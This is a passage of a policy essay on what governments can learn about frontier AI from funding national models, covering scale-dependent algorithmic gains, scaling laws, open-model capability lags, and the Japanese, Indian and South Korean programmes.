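Even if the companies published everything, a team with less computing power might not see why a method mattered, because some methods help little until the training run is very large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times more efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times more efficient in one of 10²⁵. A team that tested it only at the smaller size would conclude, correctly for its own purposes, that it was hardly worth using.

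The main evidence that real methods behave like this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate found that better algorithms made the pretraining of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a model of a given quality needed 22,000 times fewer operations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined which inventions accounted for this gain.

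Gundlach and colleagues measure the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs *C* operations to reach a certain loss and a new method needs only *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. Earlier work mostly treated *f* as fixed for each invention, but Gundlach and colleagues let it change with *C*.

The researchers first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of them had raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The researchers then compared the complete modern design with an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. All the changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76, which left a factor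 of about 290 still to explain.

The team then trained both types of network at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The Transformers' advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one, so it grew with the size of the run. If this trend holds up to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the researchers take as typical of notable models in 2023, the change of architecture brings a 352-fold gain. A better balance between parameters and training text multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the same eleven years of invention may have brought a gain of about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips over a decade.

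Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large computing budgets have benefited most from new algorithms. They add that limited computing also makes new algorithms harder to discover, because a method that reduces performance in small trials could still be valuable in large ones. A government's engineers might therefore read an accurate description of a frontier method, test it carefully on a small scale and wrongly decide that it does not work.

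The direction of this finding is more certain than the numbers. The researchers extrapolated from tiny models, tested no datasets and covered inventions only up to 2023, before most of the work on reinforcement learning. They caution that the multipliers could be sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with scale. They also mention a critic who thinks the original estimate of 22,000 may be about ten times too high. If so, there would be no gap to explain.

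Training Apertus took about one-fifteenth of 10²⁶ operations, but that is still about 500 times as many as the typical 2023 model in this analysis. In the researchers' extrapolation, the advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year as computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. If an invention's value rose at the same rate, it would be worth about two and a half times as much at 10²⁶ operations as at the scale of Apertus. A team working at Apertus's scale would therefore underestimate the invention but probably wouldn't overlook it.

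A public team could go badly wrong in its pilot trials. The Swiss trials, which decided what went into the final model, took about 10²¹ operations each. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁶ operations, the same slope gives a factor of more than fifty. These rough calculations are based on a single historical change, and few inventions will resemble the Transformer, but they suggest that a government learns more about large-scale methods from one serious run than from many small experiments.

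*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the methods found so far favour large runs, but suggests that developers found these methods because they were planning large runs. Researchers working within a fixed budget might have found different ones. If so, a public laboratory that specialised in modest budgets could make useful discoveries, although these might reveal even less about what American companies do.

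Lessons about data may transfer badly too. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text. A very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that model research mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Researchers who never reach those limits have less reason to learn how companies get past them.

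#### What scaling laws can and cannot predict

Large companies cannot test every idea at full size either. They rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs that predict the result of a large one. A simple version is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the loss after *C* operations, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from their trials. For their Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found a *b* of 0.093. With that value, fifteen times as many operations would reduce the removable part of the loss by about 22%. A public team can do this sort of forecasting as well as anyone, and Kaplan confirms that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

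This is a good answer to the claim that small runs reveal nothing about large ones. Even the sceptics' best evidence relies on small runs, since Gundlach and colleagues got their figure of 352 by extending lines fitted to very small models. Their work also shows how to look, on a limited budget, for methods whose benefit depends on scale. They compared two designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with size, which a comparison at a single size would have missed.

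Scaling laws have nevertheless misled very good researchers. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published a law implying that developers with more computing power should use most of it to train larger models, with relatively little extra text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues report that later work traced the mistake partly to the small models used in the 2020 trials. The correction accounts for the factor of 3.7 in their total. The constants also vary between studies. DeepMind's law had a *b* of 0.154, partly because it was based on different data and a different tokenizer. With that value, the same fifteenfold increase would reduce the removable loss by 34% instead of 22%.

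A scaling law also applies only while the method stays the same. Extrapolating OpenAI's trend from 2022 to 2025 would have missed the sevenfold acceleration of 2026, because the formula does not account for inventions that nobody has made yet. It also cannot show how much a lower loss improves useful ability. According to 机器之心, METR analysed the OpenAI data and found no comparable acceleration in a general index of capabilities. A public team could therefore predict fairly well how its own recipe would perform on an American company's machines, but it would need the company's recipe to predict the company's next model.

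Davidson gives a reason to think scale matters less over short periods. He guesses that companies compare each new model with one they trained fairly recently, when their computing budget was only a few times smaller. With so small a difference, the extra computing only slightly inflates the apparent gain from new algorithms. In his invented example, an efficiency gain of about threefold shrinks to 2.5-fold once both models use the same amount of computing. By the same reasoning, a public team whose training runs stayed only a few times smaller than the leaders' would see most of what the leaders see, but it would gradually lose this advantage if it fell further behind every year.

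### How far behind the followers are

Most available measurements of capability lag concern open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put their average lag behind the best closed models at around three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its general capabilities index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

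The lag is longer on particular skills. In September 2026 it was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October it was six to seven months on cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a similar cyber lag of four to seven months a little earlier, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

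Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for work that a model has not seen before.

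A lag in months can also make the leaders look closer than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the level of a new open one. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not indicate how long an open model would take to reach that score.

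There is much less evidence for national models. South Korea has measured the gap for its own entrants, and an engineer who works with Apertus estimated that its first version was around two years behind the best American systems. Most national models are weaker than the best Chinese open-weight models, so four to ten months is probably the lower end of the range for how far behind they are.

METR's time horizons show what such a delay could mean. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double 2.2 times in eight months, growing by a factor of about 4.7. If the leading model had a time horizon of 27 hours,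 a model eight months behind would have one of just under six hours. With a lag of two years, the difference would be about a hundredfold.

This is only an illustration, since it applies a lag measured on one set of tests to a trend measured on another. A follower might be eight months behind on private benchmarks but three or fifteen months behind on long software tasks. The tasks are also unusual. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that they are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and security, with clear criteria for success, and that AI performs worse on messier work.

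In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He criticises how the numbers are interpreted in absolute terms, so the ratio between a leader and a follower could still be about right. But the ratio of 4.7 doesn't measure how much more useful the American model would be in a ministry's own offices.

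The arithmetic also compares models, and a government's knowledge can be more recent than its model. Its staff can rent the latest public American system and test it the day it is released. They can also download a strong open-weight model and study it in ways that no American company would allow with its own. Even late knowledge has some use, because a team that eventually reproduces the method behind an older model can check whether what the company said about it at the time was true. That record would help an outsider decide how far to believe the next announcement, although it would be of little help if AI progressed too quickly for the decision to wait.

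The short lag of open-weight models also suggests that company secrets do not last long. If Chinese developers match American results within months, they may have found the same methods independently, or the methods may have spread. But developers can also acquire some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation without learning how its makers produced them, which makes a short lag weaker evidence of shared understanding.

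#### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and the companies have better ones. Kaplan's data include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 gives their scores on the company's version of the capabilities index as 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Fable 5.2, the strongest public Claude model in early December, scored 179.4. So Anthropic already had a better model in September than the one its customers were using more than two months later. OpenAI also reported a model from November with a lower loss than its best released system.

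Between Fable 5 in June and the internal model of November, Anthropic's best scores rose by about 3.3 points a month. At that pace, the 6.9 points between Fable 5.2 and the November model equal about two months of progress. A government whose best open-weight model was four months behind the released systems would be about six months behind what Anthropic's staff could use. The estimate is crude because it mixes two versions of an index and treats uneven progress as steady. The two-month gap between released and internal systems could grow quickly if a company kept its best systems to itself.

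No government could have discovered these three models by running a national cluster. Outsiders know about them because Kaplan chose to respond to OpenAI's disclosure with his own. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to their own staff's, so the evaluators could test such models before release. A government that could place its own experts among these evaluators, or at least question them, would learn more about unreleased progress than it could by training a model.

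### Which knowledge survives the objections

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to learning about frontier systems by building less advanced ones. The limits of public machines matter less than they seemed to before December 2026, at least for single training runs. Scale and time are serious problems for projects that rely on small trials or stop after one model, but less so for teams that regularly train large models. How much these obstacles affect a government depends on which of the four kinds of knowledge it wants.

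| Kind of knowledge | What the objections remove | What a government can still gain from its own work |
|---|---|---|
| How developers build advanced models | Current recipes, large-scale reinforcement learning and the methods that pay off only in very large runs | The general process, a sense of which costs and difficulties are plausible, and the ability to question published figures |
| What released models can do | Very little, since the government can test these models directly | Skill in designing and running tests, which does not require a home-trained model near the frontier |
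| Which unreleased systems exist and how fast they are improving | Almost everything | Better interpretation of whatever companies or independent evaluators disclose |
| What developers plan to do | Little, since training a model never revealed their plans | A rough judgement of whether an announced plan is technically feasible |

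## What ministries learn from the model projects they fund in Japan and India

Most governments that want a national model pay somebody else to train it. In Japan and India, many of the engineers work for private companies, so the ministries watch their work from outside, much as they watch OpenAI's. But the ministries can ask these companies for information in return for money and chips.

Ministries can learn about the projects they fund in several ways. Applicants have to explain what they plan to build and what it will cost. Once training starts, milestones show whether the team is on schedule, and usage records show how much computing it has used. Afterwards, the team can write a technical report, and its engineers can brief officials or go to work for them.

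All of these can fail for ordinary reasons. A company writes its application before it has run into the hard problems. If it hopes for another grant, it will propose milestones it expects to pass. Usage records show that a cluster was busy, but not why a training run failed. Technical reports tend to leave out trade secrets and embarrassing mistakes. Few engineers who can train a large model will accept a civil servant's salary. Even when they work, the knowledge reaches the office that awards the grants, which usually deals with industrial policy and has no duty to assess American AI.

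### Japan's GENIAC scheme

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and its funding agency, NEDO, have supported model developers through a scheme called GENIAC since February 2024. The scheme's stated purpose is close to learning by building. *「競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, a METI notice to applicants, cites the government's AI Strategy Council, which concluded in May 2023 that Japan should develop basic research and development ability in generative AI as quickly as possible. The council meant ability in the country as a whole, and the notice does not present the ministry's own understanding as a separate goal.

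The scheme mainly pays for computing time. Slides by 杉之尾, a METI official, give an early budget of ¥29 billion for speeding up AI development, alongside ¥156.6 billion for building computing capacity in Japan. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) lists three completed rounds and a fourth, for which the government chose 16 projects in June 2026.

The fourth round has about ¥10 billion, or roughly $62 million. NEDO pays half of a large company's eligible costs and two-thirds of a smaller company's. If the 16 projects shared the money equally and all qualified for the higher rate, each would have about $5.8 million to spend, including its own contribution. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek used for its own estimate, that would buy about 2.9 million GPU-hours, half of what Apertus took. The projects will actually get fewer GPU-hours, because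 the money also has to cover data. These budgets are respectable for specialised models but would not pay for a very large training run.

#### What the teams have to tell the government

A GENIAC application contains the kind of information that outsiders want but lack about American developers. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026), the rules for the fourth round, requires applicants to set measurable targets such as benchmark scores, estimate the computing and data they will need, and show that their engineers have experience with large numbers of GPUs. A METI bureau makes a first selection, NEDO makes a second, and teams from earlier rounds have to account for their past results. After four rounds, METI should have a useful record of what Japanese companies expected a given model to cost and what they later spent.

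METI may use project information when it makes policy. Universities and independent administrative agencies can also receive it, but only if they promise to keep it confidential and use it solely to check whether the policy worked. The outside experts who help choose the winners may use the proposals only for that purpose.

This restriction matters because Japan's AI Safety Institute belongs to such an agency. According to a NEDO prize notice, the institute works with American, British and other partners on common methods for evaluating the safety of generative AI. On a plain reading of the rules, the institute could study whether GENIAC was good value, but would need a separate agreement before using a company's training records to improve its judgement of frontier models.

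Japan's GENIAC programme requires little public reporting from the teams it funds. In the third round, under NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025), applicants could score better by releasing models, code or details of their data, but they did not have to release anything. The fourth round requires teams to share know-how, "to the extent possible", in technical blog posts or talks, but they don't have to publish the model, code or dataset.

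This arrangement may be better for learning than it looks. A frank blog post about a failed run can teach other engineers more than a set of weights with no explanation. But each company decides how much it can share, and it would often prefer to keep the interesting failures from competitors.

The teams' other duties are mostly commercial. For five years after a project ends, they have to report annually on their progress in bringing the results to market. Third-round teams also had to notify NEDO before announcing results, normally a month before a press release and two months before a press conference. None of these duties requires the engineers to tell officials what they learned about training large models.

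The fourth-round rules also require companies to protect their most important unpublished technology by limiting access to employees who need it and making those who leave promise to keep it secret. This is a sensible precaution against foreign rivals. It also means that an engineer who moved from a funded company to a ministry or the safety institute could bring general skill but could not share many of the details.

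#### Consultants in the middle

NEDO pays contractors to do much of the work through which funders normally get to know their projects. NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／生成ＡＩ基盤モデル開発のあり方及びＧＥＮＩＡＣの成果最大化に関する調査* (2025) is a call for bids on a contract worth up to ¥2.9 billion. The winner would support the model developers, help publish the results of performance tests, check progress on data and robotics projects, assist the selection committees and study trends in generative AI. The contract's maximum value is over a quarter of the fourth round's budget, though it covers more than language models.

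A flyer from NEDO (2026) for a related prize competition gives an enquiry address at Boston Consulting Group, so at least one consultancy helps run GENIAC. Hiring a consultancy lets NEDO get specialists quickly without having to keep them when the scheme ends. But if five teams struggle with the same problem, the person who notices may be a consultant, and officials will then learn of it only if the consultant includes it in a report. Sitaraman and Parek's warning about outsourcing applies here even though the scheme exists to build national ability.

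Officials do meet the companies directly. GENIAC describes an event at which Takuya Watanabe, the director of METI's AI Industry Strategy Office, spoke to 18 funded companies and about 120 other participants. People often say things in conversation that they would never put in a technical blog. But these conversations leave little record, and when an official changes jobs, the ministry loses what that person remembers of them.

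#### From very large models to specialised ones

One of the earliest projects involved large-scale pretraining. NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築* describes how Preferred Elements, a subsidiary of the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, built a 100-billion-parameter model and tested pretraining a one-trillion-parameter model. The aim was to show that Japan could build a competitive model from scratch.

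Some later projects are much more modest. In the third round, the software company ABEJA proposed further training of language models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, according to NEDO's *ロングコンテキスト対応基盤モデルとAIエージェント構築に関する研究開発*. ABEJA will not publish the versions trained on its clients' data. In the fourth round, the security company Asilla is adapting two Qwen3.5 models from China's Alibaba, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, to recognise incidents in surveillance footage. Asilla has more than 8 million recordings of unusual events for training, according to NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*.

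These are only examples, and other teams may still train from scratch. But they fit the fourth round's selection rules, which award extra points for trials with customers. Asilla's project may well be more useful to Japan's short-staffed security industry than another general chatbot. From it, METI will learn something about adapting a Chinese model to video, but very little about how Google or Anthropic pretrains its own models.

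The scheme can also mislead ministries. Preferred Elements reported that its 100-billion-parameter model beat GPT, Claude and Llama models on Jaster, a set of Japanese-language tests, using categories chosen for GENIAC. NEDO then wrote in another prize notice that the first round had produced models on a par with the best in the world. Preferred Elements' result may be accurate for those tests, but a minister who read only the notice could easily conclude that Japan had caught up, when the evidence covered one language and a particular selection of tasks.

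Other people in the system were more careful. In a July 2026 speech, Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, acknowledged that Japan still struggles to compete with the most advanced models (GENIAC, 2026). The same report quotes NEDO's chairman, Tamotsu Saito, on the "steady progress" Japan had made after falling behind the United States and China. Matsuo's judgement is more useful for deciding how far to believe an American company, but nothing in the report of his speech suggests that he based it on GENIAC's results.

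### Japan's public project and its new national company

LLM-jp avoids several of these problems by publishing its work. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo, leads the project, which it started in 2023 as a study group for researchers from universities and companies. The project aims to make large language models more transparent and reliable and, unusually for a sovereign AI project, to work out the principles by which they operate.

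In December 2024 NII released a 172-billion-parameter model that the project had trained from scratch on about 2.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the figure for Apertus, based on the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. NII announced that the model performed better than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Its researchers also published the training data, so an official or a safety researcher can trace the model's behaviour to its sources without a company's permission. Officials may not do so, however, and the model is too old and weak to reveal much about the American systems of late 2026.

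The government's largest investment is in a different project, FRONTia, which is to develop a model for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Japan will spend up to ¥1 trillion over five years, with ¥387.3 billion in the first year and later payments tied to progress. The first year's funding is nearly forty times the budget of GENIAC's fourth round.

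A new company, Noetra, will develop the model. Its core members are SoftBank, Sony, Honda and the electronics company NEC, and the essay *Against Comparative Advantage* calls their project the National Foundation Model Initiative. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, leads a parallel research programme. Jiji Press's *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports that the partners hope to release a first model by the end of March 2027 and an improved one every year after that.

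FRONTia gives the state a much closer view than GENIAC does, because NEDO is commissioning the work rather than subsidising a company's own plans. Under the project's basic plan, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, a board convened by METI helps to set the targets, and outside experts test the released models every year. The experts also consider progress elsewhere in the world before deciding whether the project should continue. Someone on the government's side therefore has to assess the leading foreign systems each year, at least well enough to compare the Japanese model with them.

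The quality of that view will depend on the tests. Under the plan, officials will revise the targets annually because there is no settled measure for models that combine text, images, sound and physical information. This is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it also makes it easier to lower a target that the project is about to miss. NEDO intends to contract out its research on foreign technical trends, so the ministry may learn about these, too, from reports written by others.

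Staff exchange is more promising here. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) announces that Noetra will rely on engineers on loan from its member companies, Preferred Networks and AIST. Preferred Elements' experience with a trillion-parameter model may thus carry over to the new project. If the AIST staff return, they will bring practical knowledge of a large commercial project back to a public institute. If they stay in industry, Japan will still benefit, but the government will gain less.

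AIST's research programme includes work on the internal structure and mechanisms of AI, as GENIAC (2026) reports from a July 2026 workshop. Two of the programme's five research areas have directors from Carnegie Mellon University. These links give the project some contact with American research, though academics have no special right to see what OpenAI or Anthropic keeps secret. NEDO also promises, in its summary of the winning proposal (*AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*), that the partners will share findings and papers quickly and release the trained weights within Japan.

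Timing is a serious weakness. Noetra expects to start operating its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs in June 2028. The cluster would have five times as many chips as Britain's Isambard-AI, and of a newer type. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 32-fold between December 2026 and June 2028. Noetra can rent machines from Japanese providers in the meantime. It planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers this financial year, many of them new recruits who need training. The government will probably learn a good deal about starting an AI laboratory well before it learns much about running one at full scale.

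At a press conference in June 2026, a journalist suggested to the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, that a model made only in Japan might seem weaker than American or Chinese ones. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026) records his reply that AIST would work with research institutions in the United States, Canada, France and Britain, and that Japanese developers would have wide access to the government-funded model. He did not predict that it would match its foreign rivals. Earlier in the press conference, he had argued that Japan's advantage lay in data from factories, care for older people, disaster response and the decommissioning of the Fukushima nuclear plant.

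*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the case for such projects more directly. Its author joined the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. The author now sees national models as insurance, because American companies may restrict access to their best systems, and open-weight models may stop being released or come from countries that a government does not trust. A national model would then serve as a fallback and improve the government's bargaining position. The essay still prioritises access to American systems, and it does not list a better-informed government as a benefit. If insurance is the main purpose, a project can succeed without teaching officials anything about the frontier.

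### The IndiaAI Mission

India launched its IndiaAI Mission in 2024 to build computing capacity and support domestic models. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the mission's budget at Rs 10,000 crore, or about $1.14 billion. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that its facility had 38,000 GPUs by early 2026, all from American suppliers. The government defends the spending as a way to reduce inequality and raise living standards, especially for people whose languages the leading American models handle badly.

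CNAS counts 11 sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country. Two of them produced models that the government showcased at its AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a publicly funded group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented Param2, which has 17 billion.

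The mission invited proposals and announced its choices in batches. In April 2025 the government named Sarvam as the first winner, from 67 applicants, and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months, about a ninth of the capacity the mission had by early 2026. Running every chip without a break would have used about 18 million GPU-hours, three times what Apertus took. Sarvam almost certainly used less, but the allocation was still large enough for a company to encounter many of the problems that small trials do not reveal.

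Test results are harder to find. Neither CNAS nor Joshi gives independent scores for Sarvam's models or Param2. South Korea, by contrast, makes its publicly supported teams compete on common tests. Without similar tests, Indian officials can see that a company has delivered a model of the promised size, but they have less evidence of how good it is.

India's arrangement could generate good usage records, because many teams draw on one national pool of computing. The mission could compare how many GPU-hours different teams needed for similar models and use the comparison to question a foreign company's figures. But the private suppliers that own many of the GPUs probably have the most detailed logs, and the government will see only what its contracts entitle it to. The same question of access will arise with the supercomputer that an Emirati state-owned group has agreed to install in India.

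The government may learn more from using the models in public services. Joshi describes how Sarvam's system, which supports all 22 of India's official languages, helps rural patients get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp. Health officials can find out which languages the system handles badly and what happens when it gives poor advice. They could then put the same questions to an American model and compare the answers. This would give them first-hand knowledge of released models, though they could gain it without the government having paid to train one.

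Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, criticise India for building "sovereign inputs" without ensuring outcomes. They find the country reasonably strong in data and computing but weaker in control over its models. They particularly regret the lack of a coordinated approach to ModelOps, the work of monitoring, correcting and retraining a model after release. A model's behaviour can change over successive updates, and a government that does not monitor those changes will miss much of what it could learn from its own project. The paper dates from November 2025, so it does not cover the models that Sarvam and BharatGen presented three months later.

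Their argument includes a simple model of how public money turns into national capacity:

capacity = 1 − *e*^(−*a* × *x*)

Here *x* is spending on data or computing, and *a* measures how well a country's institutions use the money. With one unit of spending, capacity is 0.63 if *a* is 1 and 0.86 if *a* is 2. Control over models depends on direct spending of the same kind, plus a bonus proportional to the product of data capacity and computing capacity. A country that buys 38,000 GPUs but neglects its data therefore gets only a small bonus.

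Singh and Sengupta call *a* a measure of absorptive capacity but treat it as fixed. If it rises with experience, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies, an early project such as Sarvam's is worth more than the formula suggests, because it makes later spending more productive. The government gets this extra value only if it can still draw on some of the people who gained the experience.

### Links to the people who assess frontier AI

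The most visible connection in Japan is through AIST. The slides *マルチモーダルAIのセーフティと共通基盤* (大岩, 2025), on the safety of AI that handles several kinds of data, list their author as both deputy head of an AIST research division and the person responsible for AIST's partnership with the AI Safety Institute. AIST now also helps lead FRONTia and lends engineers to Noetra. A safety official who wants to know how a large model behaves during training may therefore have colleagues to ask.

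The existence of this channel is not evidence that any information has passed through it. Neither FRONTia's basic plan nor GENIAC's fourth-round rules mention the AI Safety Institute. In the schemes' documents, METI and NEDO cite no published evaluation, testimony or policy paper that credits a funded team with changing the government's view of an American system. Tokyo's AI community is not large, so private briefings may well have taken place, but they would be hard for an outsider to detect.

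GENIAC is more formally linked to safety work through its prize competition, which has ¥800 million to award. In one category, entrants identify risks from generative AI and develop ways to reduce them, with a first prize of ¥70 million. Evaluators could use the winning methods directly, and the methods would work on foreign models as well as Japanese ones. The prize may therefore improve the government's ability to judge frontier systems more than many of the much larger grants for training models.

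India's IndiaAI Mission both pays for Sarvam's chips and includes the body meant to assess AI risks, the AI Safety Institute that the government announced in January 2025. But Joshi, CNAS, and Singh and Sengupta describe no case in which results from Sarvam or BharatGen informed an assessment of a frontier model, and no appointment of a model-builder to such work. Singh and Sengupta's complaint about weak monitoring after release suggests that India had not yet linked model-building to risk assessment for its own models, let alone for American ones.

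Both governments write the terms of their grants, so they could learn more from the projects at little cost. They could require each funded team to spend a few days a year with the national safety institute, explaining the team's failed runs and trying to reproduce a foreign developer's published results. Keeping these sessions confidential would protect commercial secrets. NEDO already awards extra points to GENIAC applicants that promise to raise wages or that hold a certificate for supporting women at work. It could also award points to applicants that agree to teach the government what they learn.

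## What South Korea learned from its national model competition

South Korea asks more of the model-builders it funds than Japan or India does. In June 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a knockout competition in which companies receive public chips and data, train models from scratch and submit them for testing about every six months. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) gives the target as at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. To choose winners, the ministry had to compare the models on common tests and examine how the companies had built them, which a ministry that funds separate projects need not do.

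### The terms of the competition

Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to drop one team per round until two remained. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes what the teams received. The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver and gave them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all five could use, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

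Kan and colleagues put the total public budget at about $350 million. By late September 2026 the government had spent about 200 billion won (roughly $150 million), according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026).

The shared data and common deadlines make the results easier to interpret. If one Korean team does much better than another, better access to Korean text is probably not the reason. Japan's GENIAC teams build different kinds of models for different customers, so METI has no comparable way to tell whether a team did well because it was good or because its task was easy.

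### January 2026 and the meaning of "from scratch"

According to Digital Today, benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points in the first round. Ten came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body. It covered mathematics, knowledge and long documents, and the country's AI Safety Institute helped assess reliability and safety. Another 20 points came from 13 well-known international benchmarks. The last ten came from five benchmarks that compared each model with the foreign model its team was trying to match.

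Ten outside experts awarded another 35 points after studying the teams' technical reports and training logs. The remaining 25 came from 49 professional users of AI, including heads of start-ups, who tried websites that ran on the models.

LG AI Research came top in all three parts. It scored 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. LG's total included full marks from users and full marks for matching one foreign model on five tests, but it earned 14.4 points out of 20 on the 13 international benchmarks. A minister who saw only the total might have missed that weaker result and concluded that South Korea was close to its target.

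The ministry eliminated NC AI, which had a low benchmark score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry removed it too because its model used image and sound encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. These are separate neural networks that turn pictures and recordings into numbers a language model can process. The licence allowed Naver to use them, and Naver said it had developed its own and could switch to them at any time. The ministry objected that Naver had not reset the encoders' weights to their starting values and trained them itself.

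Several teams had faced accusations of copying code or components, so officials had to decide what "from scratch" meant. The project notice defined an independent model as one that a Korean team had developed itself, from design to pretraining, rather than by fine-tuning a foreign model. This definition did not make clear whether a model with borrowed parts would qualify.

The ministry settled on technical, policy and ethical criteria. A team could use open-source designs, but it had to initialise the weights and train them. South Korea had to be able to keep running and improving the model without interference from a foreign licensor. The team also had to disclose its sources and respect their licences.

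Kan and colleagues complain that the government clarified the rule on components only after the teams had submitted their models. This was hard on Naver, which accepted the decision and left the project. But the ministry probably learned more from this dispute than from any other part of the round, because officials had to find out what parts make up a modern model, which of them a team can borrow without losing control, and what evidence would show where a set of weights came from.

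Training logs can provide some of that evidence. A language model with random weights assigns almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its first recorded loss is close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 11.9 for 150,000 tokens. A run that starts from another company's trained weights has a much lower initial loss. However, the language model's log would not reveal a borrowed encoder that the team had attached without training it further, so a reviewer has to ask about each component separately.

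The ministry relied on outside experts to read the logs. The experts raised doubts about the independence of Naver's model, and the ministry considered these doubts when it removed Naver, even though the company had scored enough points to pass. This is closer to what Tran asks for than anything on record in Singapore or Switzerland, although the finding was about a Korean model, not an American one.

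### August 2026 and the elimination of Motif

The ministry held an extra contest to fill the vacant place and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff. All four teams released new models in July. *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) lists their sizes as 750 billion parameters for LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, 688 billion for SK Telecom's A.X K2, 314 billion for Motif 3 and 250 billion for Upstage's Solar Open 2.

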